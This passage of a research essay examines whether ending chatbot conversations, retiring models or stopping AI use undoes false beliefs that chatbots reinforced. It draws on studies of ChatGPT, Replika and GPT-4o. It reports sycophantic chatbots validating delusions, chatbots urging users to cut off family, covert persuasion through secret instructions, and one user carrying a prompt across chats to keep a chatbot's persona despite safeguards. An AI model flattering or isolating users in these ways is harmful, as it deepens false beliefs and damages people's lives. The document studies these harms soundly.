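The ban offered a good opportunity for research because it took effect on a single date and applied only to users under 18. Researchers could have asked 17- and 18-year-old users what they thought the characters were, and whether the characters cared about them, before the change and again some months after it. A larger drop in these beliefs among the 17-year-olds would suggest that ending the conversations weakened the beliefs.

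OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT with restrictions. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. Misclassified adults can confirm their age through an outside company. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. The teenager can undo the link, but the parents are notified, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

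Under a rule in its teen version, ChatGPT should not imply to under-18s that it has feelings or consciousness, use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. This rule changes what ChatGPT says instead of ending the conversation, and it may do more to prevent a belief in the chatbot's personhood than to remove one.

*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, tested the product and found failures in five areas. Tests like this can show that a safeguard doesn't work as promised, but they don't measure what teenagers believe after using the product.

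Evidence from video games gives some reason to doubt that legal time limits reduce heavy use. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. But their data covered players of all ages, so the analysis could have missed a change among minors.

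### Ending a chat and pausing an account

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation, mainly for the models' sake. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents the feature as part of the company's research on AI welfare, a precaution in case models have interests that matter morally. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company calls a "pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content.

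Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several failed attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive exchange, or when the user asks it to. The user can then start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message in the old chat and continue from there. Anthropic included the editing option so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them. A person who wants to keep discussing a theory therefore loses almost nothing. Claude is also unlikely to end a friendly conversation about a false discovery, because it is neither abusive nor an obvious request for something harmful.

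In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The change applies to adults as well as teenagers, and OpenAI planned to introduce it over the following weeks.

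Some information remains available after such a chat ends, so starting a new one does not necessarily give the user a fresh start. Banasiak (2026), in *ChatGPT z nowymi ograniczeniami. Wszystko dla naszego dobra*, reports that ChatGPT can already use short summaries of earlier warning signs and will answer more cautiously if a user's history suggests a risk of violence.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made nearly opposite choices about people who might be dangerous. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, presumably because the chatbot could still help. OpenAI's feature can end a conversation when someone seems intent on harming another person. Ending the chat stops ChatGPT from reinforcing the user's fixation, but it also loses a chance to calm her or direct her to help. Neither company's announcement includes evidence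 about what users do or think after a chat ends.

Banasiak reports that OpenAI will issue its first report on violence prevention in early 2027 and another every six months, covering how well its safeguards work. Those reports might show how often people return after a pause and whether they return to the same subject. The figures could include a user who believes that her neighbours are persecuting her and talks of attacking them, but they would not include someone like Brooks, who wanted to warn governments and not to hurt anyone.

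### Changing the model or its memory

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages, such as those showing acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer, even if the user had chosen another one. The conversation continues, and the new model can read what came before. Brooks encountered disagreement when he took his doubts to Gemini, and the switch could expose a user to disagreement without requiring her to leave the conversation. But Brooks chose to seek a second opinion, whereas a user who dislikes her chatbot's sudden change of tone may see it as interference.

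OpenAI graded its models' replies in such conversations. In October 2025 it reported that an updated model fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often in conversations related to mental health. This is evidence that users were getting better replies, but it does not show how many users accepted them.

Memory controls limit what a chatbot retains from earlier conversations. Adults can delete saved memories, turn memory off or open a temporary chat that does not use it. Parents can turn off memory on a teenager's linked account, a control announced in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Without memory, a new chat is less likely to begin from the assumptions of the old one, and the user has to explain her theory again to a model that has no record of agreeing with it. Turning memory off may also reduce flattery, since Jain, Park and colleagues found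 that memory profiles made models more agreeable. But they measured the models' replies, not users' beliefs.

### Two weeks without AI

No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these measures changes what users already believe. Experiments in which people stop using AI altogether have measured usage and mood, and studies of companion apps that changed or closed have mostly recorded how users felt about the loss.

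*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on stopping AI use. Between May and July 2026, the researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey of the two weeks, 81% had fully complied.

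Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using AI for longer than it did in the one-day group, which is a small effect. Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The group that stopped for longer also reported more in-person contact. In about 8% of their written answers, participants mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state and general well-being did not measurably change.

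It is unclear whether the long-abstinence group went on using AI less. At the follow-up, they reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the other group did. But ChatGPT's records, which 326 people agreed to share, showed no reliable difference in messages, sessions or time spent. People who had just been paid to avoid AI may have underestimated their use. There may also have been a real reduction that was too small to detect in the records of so few people.

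Dropout makes the follow-up results somewhat less certain. About 76% of the long-abstinence group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the others. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for missing answers, but they had to assume that their data could predict who dropped out.

The experiment did not measure beliefs, but it could have done so with little extra work, because it already had established users, random assignment to a period of withdrawal, and a later survey. The researchers could have asked participants at the start how strongly they believed claims they had recently discussed with ChatGPT, then asked again after two and four weeks. A larger fall in belief in the group that had stopped for longer would be evidence that continued conversation had been sustaining those beliefs.

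Even then, the result would apply mainly to ordinary use. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude many people who felt unable to stop. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Loneliness fell more in people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not fall more in people who used ChatGPT for more hours a day, so the study is little help in predicting how the heaviest users would respond.

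### After 21 days with a companion

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared 21 days of talking to the companion chatbot Replika with 21 days of playing word games. It also tested whether people continued when they were neither interrupted nor paid to do so. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered the follow-up (22%) said they had kept using it after the trial, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word game group who had kept playing.

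Many of those who continued with Replika soon stopped. At the follow-up, six people (9% of the group) were still using it, compared with 26 (40%) who were still playing word games. Three weeks of daily conversation did not create a lasting habit for most of these participants. However, they had joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion, so the figures may greatly understate how hard it is for a devoted user to leave.

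This trial did measure one relevant belief while people were using the chatbot. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated statements about whether Replika was conscious and could feel things such as love or pain. People who had wanted company more at the start tended to give it higher ratings. The four-week survey covered participants' social lives but did not include these questions.

By then, 51 people had not used Replika since the trial ended. Asking them the same questions again would have shown whether belief in a chatbot's mind fades when the conversations stop. The ratings would have needed careful interpretation, since some people in the other group attributed mental states to their word games. A person can mildly agree that a program "remembers" or "acts" without believing that it has a mind.

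### When Replika changed

Outside experiments, companies have sometimes changed or withdrawn chatbots that people were attached to. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Users kept their accounts and their companions' names and appearance, but companions that had been romantic partners now rejected their advances. The company restored the feature in March for people who had signed up before February.

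In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how users reacted to the update. Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual. They mourned the one they had lost and valued the new version less. Posts on a Replika forum became more negative and mentioned mental health more often.

This grief is weak evidence that users believed Replika was a person, since people also cry over characters they know are fictional. It is more revealing that some users described their companion as "lobotomised", which treats the change as an injury to someone who still exists. Users who thought this way could explain how a company had changed their companion overnight without doubting that it was a person. The forum posts can't show how common this thinking was, because users who weren't upset had less reason to post.

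A complete shutdown matches withdrawal more closely. When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief like that for a dead loved one. Some tried to recreate their companions on other services from what they had saved or remembered, and they saw the relationship as continuing there. Banks surveyed users around the time of the closure, so the study can't show what they thought a year later.

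### The retirement of GPT-4o

The largest such change involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT during much of 2024 and 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After strong protests from users, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that was still a great many people given ChatGPT's size.

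Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model. Some people had built it into their work, while others described it as a unique companion. Lai found that losing the choice was a major grievance, which helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The paper's title quotes a plea not to "kill" the only model that "still feels human". The plea may express a sincere belief that the model was alive, or it may be a vivid way of saying that its replacement was cold.

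Users' old chats and saved memories remained in ChatGPT, and a newer model could continue from them. Journalists also reported that people were copying instructions and chat histories into rival services to rebuild the companion they had lost. The retirement is therefore a poor test of withdrawal for the most attached users, because many of them never stopped talking to an AI about the same things. It may be a better test of changing the source, since the replacement could be less likely to go along with what users said.

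The retirement had one advantage over the clinical cases and the studies of former sect members. OpenAI chose the date, so users did not lose access because they had begun to doubt or were recovering. Researchers could have asked GPT-4o users in January 2026 what they thought the model was and what discoveries, if any, they had made with it, then asked again in the spring and summer. They could also have recorded who had moved to another service and compared the answers with those of people whose preferred model had stayed available. Protest posts can't replace that survey, because people who quietly stopped believing would be the least likely to join the protest.

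## What can ending a conversation do about a belief already formed?

Ending a conversation stops the chatbot from changing the user's beliefs any further. But the user learns nothing new about whether a belief formed during the conversation is true, so ending it reverses that change only if the belief fades by itself.

### A model of build-up and fading

A model with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose a user discusses a theory with a chatbot every week. Each week adds 6 points to her belief on a 100-point scale, and 80% of the change she has accumulated survives to the next week. If Bₙ is the total change after n weeks, then

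Bₙ = 0.8 × Bₙ₋₁ + 6

The change is 6 points after one week, about 11 after two, about 15 after three and about 27 after ten. Its growth slows because she loses more points each week as the change gets larger. It can never pass 30 points, where the weekly loss would equal the weekly gain.

If she stops at that point, the change shrinks by a fifth each week. About 11 points are left after four weeks and about 2 after twelve, so stopping would be enough for anyone who could wait three months. But if 40% of the change she has when she stops is permanent, perhaps because she has worked out her own reasons for the theory, about 12 points would remain after twelve weeks, and nearly all of them would stay.

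Stopping after the third week limits the change to about 15 points. The table shows the long-term benefit of stopping then. The middle row uses the share of the effect that Hackenburg's team still found five to ten months after a policy conversation.

| Permanent share of the change | Points left 12 weeks after stopping at week 3 | Points left 12 weeks after stopping at week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.8 |
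| 14% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 6.5 | 11.8 |

If none of the change is permanent, stopping seven weeks earlier reduces the remaining change by less than one point. If 40% is permanent, the reduction is more than five points. Stopping early helps even more if 40% of each week's 6-point gain becomes permanent immediately. The change can then grow without limit, and twelve weeks after stopping, 25 points would remain if she had talked for ten weeks, compared with 8 if she had talked for three.

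Early interruption can also help when the whole change is temporary. In the original version, a user who continues for ten weeks is more than 20 points above where she started for about seven weeks, and might resign from her job in that time. A user who stops after three weeks never reaches 20 points. Short breaks help much less. A full week off after week ten lowers the change from 27 points to 21, but five more weeks of conversation bring it back to 27.

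### Checking the model against experiments

The model's fading rate is realistic for the first month. If 80% of a change survives each week, 41% survives four weeks, and the one-month follow-up of GPT-4o's policy conversations found that 36% to 42% had survived. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a similar rate. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more, and 60% of that difference remained three weeks later, compared with the 51% the model predicts. Over longer periods, the model fits only if some of the change is permanent or fades much more slowly.

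The evidence for the build-up is weaker. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinion moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys.

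This was a weak test of accumulation, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and four in ten people never encountered the subject. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation. Still, people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the subject were no more persuaded than those whose chats had offered the fewest, even though they had more than twice as many persuasive conversations. The effects of passing remarks may not accumulate, but the effects of weekly conversations devoted to one theory might.

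### What the model leaves out

A user's exposure to a belief can continue after she ends a conversation, although in the model it stops then. She can reread saved transcripts, take the theory to another chatbot or find other users who share it. One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into several new conversations, so ending any one of those chats would have achieved little.

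The model also leaves out what she has already done. Yang and colleagues interviewed people who had publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, some of whom had lost money or strained their relationships. Of the 185 reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Ending the conversations does not repair any of this, and some of it could sustain the belief. Having paid for a patent application gives someone a reason to keep hoping, and isolation leaves fewer people to disagree with her.

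### Adding reasons to the ending

If a belief won't fade enough by itself, the provider or someone else has to intervene. Siebert and Siebert compared several interventions in their 2024 experiment on remote work. They studied the 364 people whose opinions were still biased after they learned that the article was invented, and measured how far each group's final opinion was from its original one.

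| What people received after the retraction | Remaining distance from original opinion (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 1.41 |
| An explanation of belief perseverance | 0.84 |
| Arguments against the article's claim | 0.49 |
| The explanation and the arguments | 0.11 |

The arguments worked about as well when they showed only that the claim was unsupported as when they defended the opposite claim. This is useful for countering a private theory, which may have no established rival to defend. But the experiment took only about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the same arguments would work after months of conversation.

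The notice that closes a chat could include a rebuttal. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. After adjusting for starting beliefs, they estimated that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could be from 58% to all of it.

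A provider has the transcript, so it could tailor such a message without asking the user to explain her theory again. Its task would be harder than the researchers' was, because there is already plenty of published evidence about well-known conspiracy theories, while someone might have to check a private theory from scratch. The rebuttals also worked less well on people who had found earlier counter-arguments weak, and a user whose chatbot has answered every objection for months may find them weak too.

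### Arguing the opposite case

When nobody has a rebuttal ready, a chatbot could ask the user to make the case against her own belief. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this approach in two experiments, one on how people weigh evidence about social issues and the other on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One likely reason is that people who are told to be fair think they already are, whereas asking what they would expect to see if their belief were false gives them something specific to do.

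Writing arguments for the opposite view is a weaker remedy than reading a good rebuttal. It helped less in the 2023 firefighter experiment, perhaps because, as Siebert and Siebert suggest, some people didn't make the effort or couldn't think of good arguments. A chatbot user might also ask the chatbot to write the arguments, and it could produce a weak case that she easily dismisses.

### Asking someone else

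A second opinion helps only if it is independent of the first. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot, if asked again, will mostly give more examples chosen to fit the user's guess, as in the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths.

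Anyone checking the belief with a different AI system would ideally state the claim in neutral words, leave out the earlier chat, and not say whose idea it is. Allan Brooks got opposite answers from Gemini, perhaps partly because he worded his questions differently. The second system can't answer arguments it hasn't seen, so it could judge the claim alone first and read the transcript afterwards.

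In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that argued the opposing side changed opinions more than the other chatbots did, but participants trusted it less. Users who can end the conversation may therefore leave before hearing an argument that would have changed their minds.

People a user already trusts have an advantage in addressing such a belief, although the conversations may have damaged those relationships. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists reported cases in which chatbots told users to sever all social ties, cut off people who were helping them or see their parents as dangerous. Some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had rejected their families' concerns. A provider could let users name a trusted person while they are well, and offer to contact that person if a conversation has to end. It should ask the user again before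 doing so, because the trusted person might since have become part of the delusion.

Friends may also not know how to help. James, who had tried to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, recalls friends giving replies such as "Aw bro, that sucks" (Michigan Public, 2026). They were sympathetic, but he didn't find people who understood his experience until he contacted the support group.

A later check could catch a belief that returns. Harrison Dupré reports that the moderators of that group all do something similar when a member goes back to a chatbot, following up to make sure the person knows she can come back. A provider's check might ask, a month after the ending, how sure the user now is and whether she has discussed the theory elsewhere. It should repeat the reasons against the theory as well as the warning about the chatbot, since people may forget a bare warning sooner than the chatbot's arguments.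 The check could also revive a theory she had stopped thinking about, so it needs testing before wide adoption.

### Warning people beforehand

Preventing some of the belief change would leave less to reverse. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that language models can make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed a political question with a model trying to change their minds.

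The warning reduced the change by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable further difference. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. The warning therefore doesn't seem to have worked by making people distrust AI in general.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no such effect, probably because it gave people no information about the chatbot's motives. When the researchers disclosed the chatbot's instructions, people reported arguing back more. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that having people play the part of a language model in training also made AI persuasion less successful.

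If a warning halved the weekly gain in the model from 6 points to 3, the change after ten weeks would be about 13 points, slightly less than if the user had stopped after three weeks without a warning. But Orchinik and Rand tested one conversation and measured opinions right after it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their disclosure might lose its effect as people get used to it. A warning about hidden motives may also do little against a chatbot that has none and simply agrees with the user's idea.

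### Testing the whole course of use

Developers usually test a chatbot's safety by grading its replies in short scripted dialogues. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that such tests miss harm that builds up. A dialogue can end with an acceptable reply after the chatbot has validated a false belief many times. Many tests use about five turns, but harmful conversations can last for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In the 185 reports, people had typically used a chatbot for twelve months.

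Longer tests can reveal faults that shorter ones miss. OpenAI's 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations. This finding might mean safeguards weaken as a conversation continues, or that people talk longer to a chatbot that seems alive.

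A complete transcript shows only what the user wrote. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people after each conversation how certain they are, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. They also want researchers to record how people sleep and behave afterwards. Researchers should keep asking the same questions for months after someone stops. Otherwise a safeguard that ends conversations promptly would appear to work even if every user kept the belief.

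### A trial of different endings

A trial could compare withdrawal, disclosure and rebuttal after weeks of use. Researchers have already run parts of such a trial. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days, and Velez's team kept thousands of people on its own platform for about three months. That team's experience also suggests paying participants to discuss the chosen question, because their conversations may otherwise never give the chatbot a chance to raise it.

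Participants would spend six weeks discussing a question of little consequence, on which the evidence is mixed, with a chatbot instructed to favour one side. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of these groups:

| Group | What happens after six weeks |
|---|---|
| Continued use | The conversations go on |
| Withdrawal | The conversations stop without explanation |
| Disclosure | They stop, and people learn that the chatbot had instructions to favour one side |
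| Rebuttal | They stop, and people read answers to its main claims but nothing about its instructions |
| Disclosure and rebuttal | They stop, and people receive both |

A comparison group would talk to an even-handed chatbot for the same six weeks. Half of this group should also read the rebuttal, so that the researchers don't mistake ordinary persuasion for the removal of the other chatbot's influence.

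Researchers would survey participants immediately and again after one, three and six months. Each time, they would ask different questions about the subject and check whether participants had used other chatbots. Judging by the precision Velez's team achieved, about 500 people per group at follow-up could be enough to detect a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The subject should matter little, because the withdrawal group would not be told the truth for six months. Everyone would receive a full debriefing and rebuttal at the end.

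### Who decides what is false?

A company that corrects its users' beliefs becomes a judge of truth for very many people. It could be wrong, or have a commercial or political interest in the answer. Its defenders can reply that it already influences users through every answer its chatbot gives, and that a chatbot that automatically agrees with users isn't neutral. This is a good argument for more accurate answers, but a weaker one for contacting people after they have left the conversation.

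A narrower policy would avoid much of the problem. A provider can suggest that a user sleep, get an outside opinion or consider the opposite case without deciding whether the user's theory is true. It could rebut only claims that others can check, such as whether a formula breaks a code, and publish its reasons. Outside auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same questions to see whether its answers had become slanted, as Velez and colleagues propose. Under this policy, the provider would not rebut many spiritual beliefs, including some that do serious harm.

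Critics can also object that correction is itself persuasion, but the conspiracy experiments suggest that it at least needn't be covert. In Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation, 9.1 when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and 11.6 when the AI was told to inform rather than persuade. It fell by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. The experiment could have missed modest differences between the first three conditions, but all three clearly reduced belief.

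This doesn't fully answer the objection. Relying on factual claims doesn't guarantee truth, because false claims can persuade as well as true ones when people can't tell them apart. Openness does give people a chance to refuse the conversation, check the sources and argue back.

### Could ending the chat strengthen the belief?

Someone who thinks the authorities want to suppress her discovery may take an abrupt end to the conversation as proof. This can be reasonable from her point of view. Suppose she gives the suppression theory a 20% chance, and thinks an unexplained ending is 90% likely if the theory is true but only 30% likely if it is false. The ending then triples the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, raising her estimate to 43%. If she had known that the service closes every conversation at a certain length, the ending would have been equally likely either way and would not have changed her estimate.

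Providers should announce their rules for ending chats in advance, apply them consistently and give the reason when a chat ends. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. They cite research linking early or imposed endings in psychotherapy with worse outcomes, though people who are doing badly may also be more likely to leave. They acknowledge that this research doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, and propose supervised experiments comparing ways of ending conversations.

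### Most long conversations are harmless

Many people talk to chatbots for hours to program, write a novel or learn a language. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a proposal to add filters that flag potentially harmful use, and acknowledges that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. Many of the warnings could also be false. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones.

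A provider that ended every flagged chat would mostly interrupt people who were in no danger, and some of them would move to a service with fewer safeguards. The response to a first warning sign should therefore be a minor interruption, such as a question about what would prove the user wrong or an offer of an independent opinion. Ending the conversation makes more sense when several signs persist, for instance when a user has stopped sleeping and is about to spend her savings on a theory that no one else has checked.
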